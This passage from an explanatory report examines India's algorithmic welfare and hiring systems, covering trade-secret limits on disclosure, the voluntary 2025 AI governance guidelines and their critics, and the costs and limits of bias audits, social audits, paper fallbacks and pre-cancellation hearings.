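A different exemption, which covers software, lets offices withhold trade secrets, intellectual property and commercially confidential information if disclosure would harm a supplier's competitive position. They must release the information if the responsible authority is satisfied that the larger public interest warrants disclosure. Telangana cited its supplier's rights when it refused to release Samagra Vedika's source code.

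The public-interest override is weaker than it looks because the office that bought the software usually makes the first decision on whether the public's interest in disclosure outweighs the supplier's interest in secrecy. An applicant can appeal, but she has to argue for the release of documents she has not seen.

Records of a system's decisions and accuracy are often more useful to request than its source code. Bismillah Bee's family would have learnt more from the record that the software matched to her husband and the score it gave the match. Researchers would learn more from the threshold, the state's own accuracy tests and the number of decisions that officials reversed. A supplier could argue that its scoring method is a trade secret, but a count of wrongly cancelled cards seems unlikely to help a competitor. The law also requires offices to release the parts of a document that are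 not exempt. The simplest solution is for the state to buy software only from suppliers that agree in the contract to independent tests and publication of the results.

### The government's AI guidelines and their critics

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a committee in July 2025 to draft a framework for AI and told it to draw on existing laws, according to the Press Information Bureau. The resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, set out seven principles, including fairness and accountability, but rely mainly on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. They conclude that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" given the current level of risk.

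Amal Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told DW that India preferred self-regulation to the European Union's detailed rules because it gave developers more freedom to innovate. According to the guidelines, weak safety measures could also hold back the adoption of AI, and a new AI Safety Institute will be responsible for research, draft standards and safety testing. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, said the guidelines do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk systems, ANI reported. That is accurate as a statement of policy, but because the guidelines are voluntary, they cannot stop a state from using software that wrongly declares pensioners dead.

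A sensible argument for starting with existing law is that a ration office that cancels a card without a hearing acts unfairly whether it used AI, a spreadsheet or a clerk's guess. A law limited to AI might not cover the spreadsheet, and many of the systems that have done the most harm in India are fairly simple matching programs.

In a February 2026 report with the Internet Freedom Foundation, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate objects that existing law leaves victims to find and prove discrimination themselves. The guidelines list four acts that could deal with discrimination by recruitment software, covering disability, transgender people, wages and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Tribes. But employers have no general duty to tell applicants that they use such software. An applicant who did find out would have to gather the evidence, and a court would have to decide whether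 the employer or the developer was responsible. The atrocities act fits especially poorly because it is a criminal law written for offences such as assault, humiliation and boycotts.

Pragya Prasun and Amar Jain used existing disability law to win far-reaching orders on identity checks, so the report goes too far in concluding that relying on existing law without enforceable duties is "effectively meaningless in practice". But Prasun knew exactly which step she had failed and why. Someone whose application drops down a ranked list has no comparable evidence to show a judge, so the criticism is persuasive in those cases.

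The report also faults the guidelines for mentioning "vulnerable groups" without discussing the particular harms that Dalits, Adivasis and religious and gender minorities face. It argues that a government white paper on building legal safeguards into software has a similar gap. The white paper promises to prevent harm in advance but leaves regulators mainly to give guidance and handle complaints.

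The government has made binding rules about other uses of AI. On 10 February 2026, it issued rules on synthetic content such as deepfakes, which impose duties on the online services that create or spread it. Those rules do not cover decisions about food, pensions or jobs.

### Comparing the remedies

Five proposals come up repeatedly in the debate. They deal with different problems, and only a bias audit is designed to measure discrimination.

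| Remedy | What it can catch or prevent | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit by caste, gender and disability | Higher error rates for one group | Surveys and access to decisions | Needs data on people's groups |
| Process audit before rollout | Missing notices, untested software, no fallback | Staff time and a delayed launch | Cannot show who will fail in real use |
| Public social audit | False entries about real people | Auditors and village meetings | Exposes people to local pressure |
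| Paper fallback | Refusals caused by failed scans or lost signals | Staff time and some fraud | Officials may not offer it |
| Hearing before a benefit stops | Wrongful removal | Hearings and payments to ineligible people | Does not help new applicants |

Bias audits are lacking, but a state could afford one for a programme that serves millions. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 5%, an audit needs about 430 people in each group. For rates of 2% and 1%, it needs about 2,300. Finding enough disabled Dalit women would take targeted recruitment. Agreement to require audits may be harder to get than the money for them. In January 2026, the Supreme Court suspended new university equity regulations, which challengers called unfair to general-category students. The judges found the regulations vague and easy to misuse, according to Supreme Court Observer.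 A rule requiring caste audits could face similar opposition.

A process audit needs no caste data, so it should be the easiest of the five to require everywhere. An auditor reads the procedure, runs a pilot and checks what happens when a scan fails or a record is wrong. This would probably have caught Haryana's missing text message, and it would have shown that the rural attendance app had not had a proper trial. However, a system can pass this audit and still make more errors for Dalit labourers than for others.

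In a social audit, trained auditors check official records with the people named in them, then read out the findings at a public meeting where officials have to answer. The 2005 rural employment law made these audits compulsory, so India already has people who know how to run them. Social audits are well suited to finding living people whom a database lists as dead, but less suited to checking disability or family income, which many people would not want discussed in front of neighbours. A Dalit labourer may also be afraid to contradict a dominant-caste official in public.

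Paper fallbacks help people immediately, without requiring anyone to prove discrimination. Checking how often each ration shop uses them would help catch dishonest shopkeepers and identify shops that never use them, which may be turning people away.

Requiring a hearing before the state stops a benefit costs more, and how much more depends on how often the state is wrong. Haryana stopped 104,655 pensions in 2022 and early 2023 and later restored 67,614 of them. Suppose each pension was worth ₹1,000 a month and a hearing took two months to arrange. Paying everyone for those two months would have cost about ₹74 million for the pensions that stayed stopped, and would have spared the other pensioners a gap of about ₹135 million in payments. The balance is less favourable for ration cards, because Haryana had restored only 14% of those it cancelled. For each family whose card it restored, the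 state would also have kept supplying more than six families whose cards stayed cancelled, though some of those may have been eligible too.

Hearings also take staff. An officer who gave 20 families a day a proper hearing would get through about 5,000 cases a year, so Haryana's 960,235 cancelled cards would have kept 192 officers busy for a year. If a state tries to go faster, the hearings can become a formality, as they did for many voters in West Bengal. The state would do better to remove names in smaller batches, starting with the cases where the evidence is strongest. For a reported death, a home visit could replace the hearing.

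Hearings and paper fallbacks should come first in welfare programmes, because they protect a hungry family before anyone has worked out why the software failed. They would not help a Dalit engineer whose job application a private company's software has ranked too low, because she has no benefit to keep and no failed scan to show an official. Only a bias audit, of the five measures, is likely to reveal the problem in her case, and no general law requires the employer to carry one out.
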